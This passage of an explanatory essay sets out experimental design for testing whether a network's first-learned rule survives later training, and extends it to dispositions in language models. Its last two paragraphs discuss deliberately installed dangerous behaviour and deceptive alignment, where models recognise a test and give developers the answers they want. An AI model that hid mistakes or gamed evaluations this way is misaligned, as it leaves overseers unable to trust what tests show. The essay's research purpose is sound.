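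Weight decay can replace one solution with another even when both fit the data equally well, so its effect should be tested separately. Running the shared training at several decay strengths, including zero, would show whether the gap between the groups closes because of the data or because of the decay. The two groups should also start the shared training with weights of similar overall size. If rule Y took much larger weights to learn, the same decay would affect that group more strongly, and an effect of weight size could be mistaken for an effect of training history.

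A third group should train on the shared data from random weights. If its networks nearly always end with Y, the shared training favours Y, and the useful test is whether networks that start with X keep it. If they split between X and Y, chance alone can produce either solution, so the experiment needs many seeds to distinguish the effect of the first stage from random variation. Using the same seeds in both groups would help.

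If the shares in each group vary between networks with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, then with five networks per group, a measured ratio of 0.50 would be compatible with anything from about 0.2 to 0.8. With 20 networks per group, the range narrows to about 0.4 to 0.6.

In language tasks, some of the apparent variation between seeds comes from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on the whole population of possible examples. By that estimate, more than 90% of the variance came from the choice of examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation reflected real differences between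 the trained models. The table experiment avoids this problem because it can test every cell on which the rules disagree.

### From rules to dispositions

For a language model, X and Y would be dispositions, such as admitting a mistake or hiding it when nobody is likely to notice. Researchers already use part of this design. In episode *39* (2024) of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger describes how he and his colleagues built a model with a dangerous behaviour and then tested which training techniques might remove it. He distinguishes this from studying the conditions under which such behaviour arises. An installed disposition might be more or less durable than one developed during ordinary training, so a persistence ratio for the first wouldn't necessarily apply to the second.

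Deceptive alignment would be harder to measure this way, because the ratio depends on behaviour in the test. If both groups of models learned to recognise the test and give the answers their developers want, the gap would close and the ratio would fall to 0, although the models' values might be as different as before. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the models' internal computations as well as their answers.
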